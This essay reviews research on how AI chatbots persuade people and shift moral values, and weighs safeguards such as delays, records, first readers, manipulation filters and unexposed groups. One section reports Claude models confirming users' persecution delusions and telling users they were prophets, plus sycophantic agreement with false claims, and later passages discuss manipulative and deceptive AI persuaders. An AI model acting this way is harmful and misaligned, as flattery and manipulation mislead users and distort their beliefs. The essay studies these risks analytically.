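Each chatbot moved people towards its own theory. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological scores and 0.98 in their utilitarian scores. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are large, but changing a few verdicts can change the scores a lot. If the person in the example accepted two more of the beneficial harms, her *U* would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. The dilemmas were also the same each time, so some participants may have repeated their earlier verdicts from memory, although Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this.

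In a second experiment, 274 Americans talked to one of the chatbots or to neither, and then rated 11 proposed laws that the chatbots had not discussed, including legal euthanasia and mandatory vaccination. According to the researchers' statistical model, the deontological chatbot made people more deontological, and this made them less willing to vote for any of the 11 laws. The researchers think this is because supporting a new policy feels morally riskier than leaving things alone. The utilitarian chatbot had no consistent effect on these opinions. A committee that became more reluctant in this way might vote differently on almost everything, even if nobody had argued with its members about any particular proposal.

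In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then tried to move each rating towards the middle. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 on average, and low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still present two weeks later, while conversations with a neutral chatbot did not change ratings. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them.

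*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that AI advice about a moral dilemma influenced people whether or not it came with reasons, perhaps because dilemmas are uncomfortable and any advice brings relief. But *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI advice with reasons moved people about as much as social pressure from other humans, while unexplained advice moved them less.

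Conversations with AI can shift people's values even when no one intends it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed everyday dilemmas with a language model that had no instruction to favour either side, then wrote advice for the person facing the dilemma. The conversations temporarily moved their value priorities towards more personal concerns.

### Changing an answer and changing a value

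A person's answer on a scale can move a long way without any change in what she cares about. Suppose a woman rates a carbon tax at 40 out of 100 because she thinks it would hurt poor families. A chatbot tells her that the government could return the money to those families, and she raises her rating to 60. She still cares about poor families as much as before, so in the simple model of a deliberator, only her beliefs, *B*, have changed. The political experiments probably measured many changes like this one, since the AI models persuaded people mainly with factual claims.

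If her values, *V*, had changed, she would also judge differently in cases nobody had discussed with her, and would make some sacrifice for what she now cared about. By this standard, the results from Hong Kong look shallow, although the paper's title refers to "values". Someone who had come to think that favouring relatives was less wrong would presumably want a milder punishment for it, but opinions about punishment barely changed along with the ratings. Teng and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people decide about punishment separately and that the chatbot had argued only about immorality. The effect on the 11 laws is better evidence of a deeper change because it extended to new questions, though the researchers measured it in the same session.

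A change in someone's standards, *S*, would be harder to detect, because researchers would have to ask people, before and after, what could persuade them that they were wrong. These experiments recorded only verdicts and opinions, so they can't show whether a chatbot has ever made anyone's change of values self-endorsing.

### Agreement and delusion

In most of these experiments, researchers told the chatbot what to argue for. In ordinary use, the user often determines what it argues for, because training on human approval can reward a model for agreeing. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which a user kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the false statement. Some models switched unpredictably between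 accepting and rejecting it.

The best evidence about everyday use comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude models from one week in December 2025. It assessed the risk that a user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that depend on personal values. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the risk in the rest as mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

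Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed delusions. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, users described coincidences and technical faults as proof that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It told other users that they really were prophets or divine beings. Claude usually agreed with what users already suspected rather than inventing these ideas, and the beliefs became more elaborate as users built on its agreement. Sharma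 and colleagues also cite reports linking long exchanges with chatbots to delusions and real harm.

A group of philosophers could get into a similar loop with a favourite theory. Each might suggest a bold extension, be told it was insightful, and extend it further. The result would sound far more respectable than a delusion about spies, so outsiders would be slower to notice the problem.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no case in which a user's value judgements had been distorted. These results offer limited reassurance because the signs they could look for included regret, as when users said of messages Claude had drafted for them, "it wasn't me", and a search for regret would miss any change that users had come to endorse.

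Users' ratings would not reveal the problem either, because in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use to score answers during training. It sometimes favoured the riskier answer, although it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

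### Outside the experiments

Sceptics accept that AI can persuade people who sit down to talk with it, but doubt that this happens much in ordinary life. Their best evidence is a field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). Some participants received a chatbot for everyday use that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

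*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found little sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and then did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign sent chatbot messages to voters, and only 1.7% replied. These results are weak evidence about how well AI persuades people in conversation, because advertisements can't respond to the viewer and polls miss for many reasons. But they support the argument of Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon, 2026).

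In experiments on political issues, 48% of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a human. These results count against another expectation of some sceptics, that people will resist conclusions they don't like. Tadepalli replies that people who volunteer for such studies probably don't hold their opinions very strongly. That may be right, and few people care about a transport policy as much as about their children or their faith.

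Inattention will not protect committee members from persuasion if they have agreed to spend years listening to arguments, so Kalla's result for the openly persuasive conversation is more relevant to them.

### Years with a trusted adviser

People who worry about these results point out that a typical experiment involves one short conversation with an unfamiliar AI. After a handoff, deliberators might consult the same AI advisers for years. They might learn when to trust those advisers, or just come to trust them more.

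Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested on a small scale whether people learn which chatbots to trust. Participants answered puzzles about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that was either always right or always wrong. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants learned quickly which to trust, relying on the accurate chatbot 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. When the researchers revealed nothing, the inaccurate chatbot persuaded participants 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, so they had not learned which to trust. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

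Deliberators would mostly be like the people who never saw the answers. An AI adviser could earn their trust through years of correct forecasts and medical advice, where feedback is plentiful. They might then trust its views on population ethics too, even though they would get almost no feedback on whether those views were right.

People may also argue back less against an AI than they would against a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Mill wanted people to test their beliefs against a skilful opponent, but an AI opponent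 is of little use for this if people don't argue back. A warning may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short one before the conversation gave some protection, though people might stop heeding it after many conversations.

How much repeated conversations add up depends on how the effects fade. Suppose that a monthly conversation moves someone 10 points and that 40% of her total shift survives until the next one. Just after each conversation, her shift levels off at

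10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

But at that rate only about 1% of a single conversation's effect would remain after five months, whereas roughly a seventh remained after five to ten months in the 2026 experiments. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it suggests that forgetting slows down and part of the effect lasts. If one point in every ten were permanent, five years of monthly conversations would add 60 points, though the effect would presumably shrink as people neared the end of the scale or got used to the arguments. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between these two estimates, and an eight-week experiment that raised the subject only occasionally can't narrow the range much.

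More capable systems may not be much more persuasive. If the trend that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 continues, a hundred times more computing power would add only about 3 points, although better training could add more. When AI systems had to write as briefly and slowly as champion debaters, they persuaded people no better than the debaters did. So far, AI systems seem to persuade people better by saying more, and these experiments give no sign that they have found weaknesses in human judgement that skilled debaters don't know about. But the researchers told the systems to persuade people with information and didn't ask them to search for such weaknesses. The experiments also report averages over thousands of people. An argument that permanently changed one reader in a hundred and left most unmoved would hardly affect an average, but it could still decide a vote on a committee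 whose members had all read it.

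## What protection would require and what it would cost

The committee could keep some members from reading such an argument, or limit what they can do soon after reading it. It could do this in several ways, each of which mainly addresses one of the three obstacles that can keep a changed person from changing back.

| Safeguard | Obstacle it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Recording judgements before reading | She can't unlearn the argument or reconstruct her old view |
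| Waiting before acting | She doesn't want to go back, at least at first |
| Receiving a verdict without its argument | She can't unlearn the argument |
| A small group reading first | Nobody is left to object |
| AI critics | She doesn't want to go back |
| Filters that flag manipulation | She can't unlearn the argument |
| Unexposed groups | Nobody is left to object |

### Records and delays

Before Nora opens the egoist novel, she could write down how much she gives to strangers, which acts she thinks are wrong, and what would convince her that she had made a mistake. Fischhoff's students couldn't work out what they would have thought if they hadn't known how a war ended. With a written record, Nora wouldn't have to guess at her earlier views. The entry about mistakes may be the most useful, because it preserves some of her standards as well as her values. If she has written that abandoning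 a sick friend would show that something had gone wrong, she can't later claim she never thought so.

A record of Maria's old views won't give her a reason to return to them, and she may read it as adults read their teenage diaries. It also covers only the questions she had thought of. Before she heard that minds could be copied, she could not have written down what she meant by "surviving". Someone also has to protect the record from tampering, since when software altered participants' answers at Lund, they defended opinions they had never held. A committee could give its record legal force, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority to depart from it, but this would also protect the members' old mistakes.

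A delay between accepting an argument and acting on it is almost as simple. The committee votes, but its decision takes effect a year later, and members can withdraw in the meantime. Governments have tried similar rules for guns and sales contracts, with different results.

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared American states that changed their waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014 with states that didn't. It estimated that making people wait for a handgun, typically for two to seven days, reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. The estimate for homicides was the same for the 1990s alone, when a federal law imposed waiting periods on 19 states. But a study by Griffin Edwards and colleagues, as described by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, found that delays prevent suicides but not homicides. A literature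 review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* rates the evidence on firearm suicides as "moderate". Delays probably prevent suicides because suicidal impulses often pass within days.

Cooling-off periods for consumers seem to do much less. American law gives people three days to cancel many contracts they sign at home. Sovern (2014), *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses covered by such rules, which reported that few customers cancelled. Of the sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that no customer had ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told customers about the right in person. Sovern later told Marketplace (2024) that low use might mean that the rules make sellers offer better deals, or that the rules do no good. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered the question said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing.

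Whether a decision stands by default seems to matter a great deal. Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) describes an Australian experiment in which no participants changed their decision when they had to get in touch to do so. When the researchers contacted people and asked them to confirm their choice, 30% switched. This suggests that a committee's decision should lapse unless its members confirm it at the end of the year. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* proposes a similar default for sales contracts. It also warns that cooling-off periods encourage sellers to create a commitment that will outlast the period, for instance by having customers fill out the agreement themselves. An AI adviser could create commitment in a similar way by asking members to write the case for its conclusion in their own words, since giving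 reasons strengthened the effect at Lund.

According to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria*, a delay is most likely to help people who decided under pressure or in a passing emotional state, or who will probably learn something new before it ends. It should also help against ordinary AI persuasion, which mostly wears off within months, at least if members stop discussing the subject with the same AI system. But a delay does little for someone whose standards have changed, because she will probably still approve of the decision when the year is over.

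### Verdicts and first readers

People won't need to unlearn an argument if they are told only its conclusion, or only whether an AI system judges it sound. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) gives some reason to withhold the argument itself. In its experiment, 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after an AI system labelled them true or false, sometimes with an explanation. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones. But verdicts without explanations can influence people too, as the research on unexplained moral advice found.

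A verdict from a very accurate AI system may still be weak evidence that an argument is sound. Suppose again that only 10 of 1,000 arguments are sound, and that the system classifies 99% of both sound and unsound arguments correctly. On average, it will classify 9.9 of the 10 sound arguments as sound, but also 9.9 of the 990 unsound ones. An argument it classifies as sound then has only a 50% chance of being sound. Nobody knows how accurate such a system is about ethics, so a committee that acts on its verdicts has in effect handed the decision to the system.

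Verdicts are more useful on narrower questions. Without reading the forty-page argument about future generations, members could ask whether "harm" means the same thing throughout, how many earlier readers changed their minds, how many regretted it within a year, and whether the order of reading made a difference. The answers would let members apply several of the tests Nora considered for the novel, and people could check some of the answers against records.

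To get such answers, somebody has to read the argument first. A committee of 50 could choose five members by lot and watch them for a year while the other 45 remained able to object. Volunteers would be a worse choice, because people eager to read a dangerous argument may react to it unusually. Before the five began, the whole committee would write down the questions it planned to ask them. It would also test them on forecasting and other subjects with checkable answers. If the readers got worse at these subjects, the others would have a warning that didn't depend on anyone's moral views.

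Five readers are too few to reveal a rare effect. If an argument permanently changes one reader in a hundred, there is about a 95% chance that none of the five will change. A study would need about 300 readers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

The opposite result, in which all five come back as enthusiastic egoists but are otherwise unchanged, is also awkward. They will want to explain why they changed their minds, and their explanation will expose everyone else to the argument. If they must keep it to themselves, the committee will again have only a verdict from other people, in this case friends, without the argument behind it.

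### Critics

An AI critic would let members read the argument but would argue against it. Someone who has accepted the argument may not want to go back, and a good objection could give her a reason to. The conspiracy experiments provide evidence that this can work, since a chatbot that rebutted its own false claims more than undid their effect. But those claims were false in ways that could be checked. If the critic only tries to win, the result may depend on which system is more persuasive, and a critic built from the same model as the argument's author may overlook the same mistakes.

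In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) suggests a different role for AI, modelled on a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor makes sure students have considered the central questions rather than trying to convince them of a view, and they may well reach a conclusion that the tutor rejects. For example, the tutor might ask students who think that knowledge is justified true belief about a woman who believes it is noon because her watch shows noon. It is noon, but the watch has stopped. Most students conclude that she doesn't know the time and revise their definition, using their own judgment to answer a question the tutor raised.

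Koralus calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", roughly a state in which considering any further question from an appropriate range wouldn't change a person's judgement. A tutor could ask Nora what her egoism implies about her sick friend, and if she hadn't thought about that, she might change her mind. But a thorough convert would also be in equilibrium if she answered every question by her new standards. Someone must also decide which questions are appropriate, and Koralus grants that this can't be fully answered. He also accepts that a sophist can superficially resemble a philosopher, so he thinks the AI system must itself be seeking the truth, but Nora would have no easy way to check whether it is.

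### Filters

A filter examines a message before or while a person reads it, then blocks it or adds a warning. Researchers are building early versions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that exposes manipulative tactics during a conversation with an AI system, and *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a second AI system that watches the conversation for the user. In one experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, some participants also learned which way the chatbot was instructed to push them. That kind of warning requires someone to know the chatbot's instructions.

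*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* points out that too many warnings could overwhelm people or make them distrust everything. A committee that distrusted every argument would learn nothing. Training may help people distrust more selectively. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who trained by playing the part of a language model were more resistant to potentially manipulative persuasion, but viewed ethical AI recommendations more favourably.

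Deciding what a filter should flag is harder. *LLM Wardens* adopts a definition of manipulation as misrepresenting facts and appealing to people's biases. The egoist novel contains no falsehoods, so a filter using this definition might well miss it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) reports that AI judges generally detected manipulation on factual questions only when they could see the source documents, though they also did well on questions about attitudes.

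In a discussion of this problem with Wei Dai, Paul Christiano imagined a future in which automated systems look at most messages before he does and tell him what effect they are meant to have. Dai asked how such a system would deal with an attacker who tells an AI to "interact with Paul in my name" for as long as it takes to convert him to some moral theory. Every message might look like part of an ordinary conversation about ethics.

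Dai considered a solution in which Christiano's AI would predict what an uncompromised Dai would say and flag anything unusual. But people sometimes change their minds in unexpected directions for good reasons. If Dai did so, Dai's own AI might warn that Christiano's AI would flag the new view, and Dai might keep quiet. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters' models allowed for than on what people thought. A bad model could also become permanent, because nobody could tell whether a proposed change was an improvement or an attempt to corrupt it.

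Christiano would have his AI predict how a message would affect him, without guessing whether the sender was malicious. He thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If an attacker writes many messages and sends the one most likely to mislead him, an equally capable defender can predict that message's effect just as well.

He sketched a proof for a simple case. Let *X* be the judgement he would reach after ideal deliberation, *X*′ the one he actually reaches, and *X*″ his AI's best estimate of *X* after seeing *X*′. Suppose an attacker sends a message to distort *X*′. If the AI has all the attacker's information, it can correct for the distortion, so the attacker can't push *X*″ in a predictable direction. For example, suppose an essay adds 30 points to any reader's confidence whether or not its conclusion is true. An AI with that information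 will treat a confidence of 80% after reading as if it were 50%.

Christiano admitted that reality is more complicated. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation, and the attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't. The defender also sees only the message the attacker sent, not the alternatives. Suppose an ordinary speaker's remarks are equally likely to move Alice slightly towards or away from a conclusion. Bob's AI drafts five such remarks at each turn and sends the one that moves her furthest towards it. At least one of the five will move her that way 31 times out of 32, so the chance that ten messages in a row all do so is about 73%. With an ordinary speaker it would be about 0.1%, so Alice's AI would soon have good reason to warn her.

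But if the conclusion is well supported, an honest speaker's remarks might move Alice towards it nine times out of ten. The chance that ten honest remarks in a row would do so is then about 35%. Bob's AI would manage it almost every time, so the pattern would be only about three times as likely with manipulation as without it. To interpret the pattern, Alice's AI would need to know how strong the honest case is, which is what Alice is trying to find out.

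Dai's central objection was that the error might be philosophical, in which case neither Christiano nor his AI could detect it without knowing which kinds of philosophical reasoning are reliable. Christiano replied that people could put off moral deliberation during the most dangerous period and tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried that people would keep arguing on the internet anyway. A committee whose job is to deliberate can postpone the problem only until it starts deliberating.

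### Groups that have not heard the argument

If no filter can recognise every bad argument, some people could instead avoid hearing a particular one. Courts do something similar when they sequester a jury, keeping the jurors together and away from outside influence. New York once required this for every jury deliberating in a criminal case. A 1995 law let judges send jurors home overnight, except in the most serious cases. According to Lippman's *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials*, the state saved over $1.85 million while the law was in effect, and the extra mistrials some people had predicted did not occur. Juries also became more representative, because people with family or religious duties that ruled out sequestration could serve.

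A count of mistrials can't show whether outside information affected the verdicts. The effect on who could serve is more relevant here, since a group that had to cut itself off for decades would attract very unusual people. Isolation can also harm the deliberation it is meant to protect. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that a juror in O.J. Simpson's murder trial went "stir-crazy" and needed hospital treatment for high blood pressure. Some lawyers and social scientists blamed the long isolation for the jury's short deliberation of about four hours. Critics of sequestration add that jurors spend their days with court officers, whom people tend to associate with the prosecution. An unexposed group would similarly depend on whoever controlled its news.

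Unexposed groups could live much more freely than sequestered jurors, because they would have to avoid only one argument. But they would have to avoid it for much longer. Suppose there are 20 groups, and each has a 5% chance every year of hearing the idea. After 30 years, the expected number that still haven't heard it is

20 × 0.95³⁰ ≈ 4.3.

If the groups' chances are independent, there is less than a 1% chance that none will be left. After a century, the expected number of surviving groups falls to about 0.1. To expect four by then, people would have to start with nearly 700 groups or reduce the yearly risk to about 1.6%. A single leak could also reach every group at once. If the chance of that is 1% each year, it is 26% over 30 years, however many groups there are.

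Suppose that after 30 years, 12 of the 16 groups that have heard the argument want to fill distant galaxies with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, and none of the four groups that haven't heard it do. The argument may have caused the difference, but more curious or better-connected groups probably heard it sooner and might have favoured the plan anyway. To rule this out, someone would have to randomly assign which groups hear the argument and when. Even then, the comparison would show only that the argument changed people, not whether the change was for the better. Groups that had heard the case against slavery would also have disagreed with groups that hadn't.

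The unexposed groups would still be useful, because they could say which of the converts' new habits seemed strange to them, as the convert's relative did. People could also expose the remaining groups to the argument one at a time, under different conditions. One group might read the strongest objections first, and another might read a version by a different author. If both reached the same conclusion as the earlier converts, the argument's success would be less likely to depend on the reading order or the author's style. Each trial would leave one fewer unexposed group. Christiano's separate groups could also serve this purpose.

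When the argument is right, delaying it harms someone. Suppose it shows that farmed insects suffer terribly. Sixteen groups stop farming them, but four carry on for 30 years because nobody may tell them why they should stop. The insects don't benefit from the comparison. The other groups could pay the four to stop without giving a reason, but that would be another verdict without its argument, and it would work only if the four trusted whoever made the offer.

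### Metaphilosophical paternalism

People could learn much more from comparing groups if they knew what good philosophical reasoning looks like. Dai suggests "metaphilosophical paternalism", in which AI systems use a true theory of metaphilosophy to support people's philosophical reasoning and correct its errors. The theory would explain what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. The aim is to protect people from persuasive attacks and from their own mistakes.

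Such a system would judge the reasoning and leave people free to reach any conclusion that good reasoning supports. Lean does this for mathematics by rejecting faulty steps in a proof, whatever the theorem. A full theory of metaphilosophy would have to go much further and specify, for instance, how much weight intuitions about particular cases deserve and when to distrust a value because of its origin. The system could then help even someone whose standards had changed, by showing her that the new ones were worse according to a theory she also accepted.

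Nobody has such a theory. Dai wants researchers to develop one, which would probably take decades, before people rely on AI in this way. In a Forethought podcast from June 2026, Dai was still discussing whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future.

The word "paternalism" suggests that some authority would impose the theory on everyone, but Dai hopes this won't be necessary. There is little controversy today about what counts as correct reasoning in mathematics or science, and Dai thinks that, with enough time and effort, most people might come to agree about philosophy too.

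A participant in the discussion doubted this, because many people will judge any theory of good reasoning by whether it leaves their own beliefs intact. A believer who learns that the theory undermines her scripture will conclude that the theory is flawed. The participant thought that only persuasion tactics that could equally have convinced her of many other things would change her mind, and the theory was meant to prevent people from using such tactics.

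Dai agreed that this is quite plausible and claimed only "some hope". The theory may attract nearly everyone even though it contradicts some of their deepest beliefs. Or the contradiction may emerge only after more computation than anyone can yet carry out, so people would have no such reason to reject the theory at the start. Dai added that how to treat people who reject the theory is itself a philosophical question, which the theory could help answer. It might justify persuading them by such tactics or imposing a policy centrally, or it might help people find more ethical ways to persuade them.

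The suggestion about timing is the least reassuring, since people who accepted the theory before they knew what it implied could withdraw their support once they found out. The theory's opponents will also think it circular to use the theory to decide how to treat them. Dai could fairly answer that every way of treating them, including leaving them alone, relies on some view about good reasoning.

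The same critic suspected there may be no good theory to find, especially if it has to be clearer and more certain than mathematical reasoning. Dai had meant clearer than our present understanding of mathematical reasoning, which is far from complete. Philosophers still disagree, for example, about whether mathematical objects exist independently of us. Dai accepted that the search might fail, but thought this would be very strange, because then in most of philosophy nobody could determine how good an argument is, even with unlimited time and computing power. Many people say that morality is subjective, but hardly anyone says that this claim is itself subjective.

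Another commenter thinks Dai may overestimate the difficulty by confusing uncertainty about a question that has an answer with indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two feel alike, but the indecision ends when the person chooses one way of reasoning. If much of metaphilosophy involves this kind of indecision, more research won't settle it, and an AI system that corrected people's reasoning would be enforcing somebody's choice.

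### Who would choose the filter

Whoever decides what a filter blocks already has some of that power. Officials who screen arguments for others might give up bans if they could require a delay instead. Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, tested something similar with a representative sample of Americans. Participants could limit how many of 25 boxes another person was allowed to open. Each box held $20, but one, chosen at random, would wipe out all the winnings.

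They expected people to take less risk when given a day to think, yet they set the same limit with or without that day. When they could impose the waiting period themselves, those who did so did not relax the limit in return. They tended to allow more boxes than they personally thought right, which left some room for choice. A game with boxes is very different from a moral argument, but the result suggests that milder safeguards may not replace stricter ones.

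Koralus gives several reasons to distrust filters with centrally chosen criteria. Such filters would pass everyone's learning through one fixed model of the world, so people would seldom consider options that the model excluded. Persuaders would also have only one set of criteria to satisfy, and could design arguments to meet it, just as businesses already design web pages to rank well in search engines and chatbot answers. If the filter were personalised, people would see different things and would find it hard to complain together about what was missing.

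Letting each community choose its own filter would avoid some of these problems. Suppose each filter wrongly blocks 30% of sound arguments and lets through 10% of corrupting ones. With a single central filter, 30% of sound arguments reach nobody. With ten independent filters, nearly every sound argument reaches at least one community, but so do about 65% of the corrupting ones. This may be worthwhile if communities can learn from one another without all adopting the same mistake. But people would choose filters according to the values they already have, and the people most sure of themselves would choose the strictest.

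### Closed communities

In 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research explored where this could lead by imagining Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 who still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. In his scenario, AI systems haven't taken over, no small group has seized power, and nobody needs to work. Governments don't force people to hear other views, but they do put some limits on people's freedom to shut those views out.

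Shlegeris expects AI to make the outside world more frightening. AI systems could try out provocative ideas much faster than human writers do, and their labour would be so cheap that planning an elaborate manipulation of almost anyone would be worthwhile. Parents would be right to fear this, but they would also have far better ways to keep the outside world out. An AI system could write ten thousand gripping novels that reflect the parents' values, teach calculus superbly without ever mentioning evolution, and read all of their children's incoming messages. If nobody needs a job, children lose little by growing up apart. If people stop ageing, the elders who made the rules may still be enforcing them a thousand years later.

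In his example, a pastor asks an AI what more contact with AI will mean for the congregation. The AI replies that members will grow more faithful if they use AI to defend their faith, and will otherwise lose their religion. It then recommends content filters, monitoring and lessons that prepare children to resist doubt. Some of the congregation follow this advice and keep their faith for a very long time.

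Many people Shlegeris knows expect such communities to open up eventually, because people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. He thinks these acquaintances wrongly assume that most people are like them. He expects devout believers to abandon a superintelligent AI that tells them their faith is unfounded, perhaps for an equally capable one that agrees with them. He isn't confident that any of this will happen. If it does, the communities could matter to everyone else, because a future society might give votes only to people who were alive when AI transformed the world, and the communities' members could remain a large voting bloc.

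Many Americans have left the religion they grew up in, which is some evidence against his view. But they could meet people with other beliefs, and the monitoring he describes would prevent most such meetings.

The congregation uses the same tools that would protect deliberators, and for its first 30 years it would be hard to tell from an unexposed group. The main difference is that the unexposed group is supposed to hear the argument eventually. Its founders could set a date for the reading, leave a sealed copy with outsiders and give every member the right to leave sooner. But by then most members might have grown up in the group and learned to see the argument as dangerous. They could vote to postpone the reading, much as Hanson expects people in a long reflection to keep extending it. Outsiders would then have to either respect the vote or expose people against their will to an argument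 that might change them permanently.

Children make this choice harder, because they never agreed to the arrangement. Their parents can reasonably fear an outside world full of expert manipulation, and a child who hears everything at fifteen may be less able to cope with it than the adults were. But if the withheld argument is a true moral discovery, the children will live by a mistake that other people have already corrected, and a right to leave will help them little if they don't know of any reason to use it.
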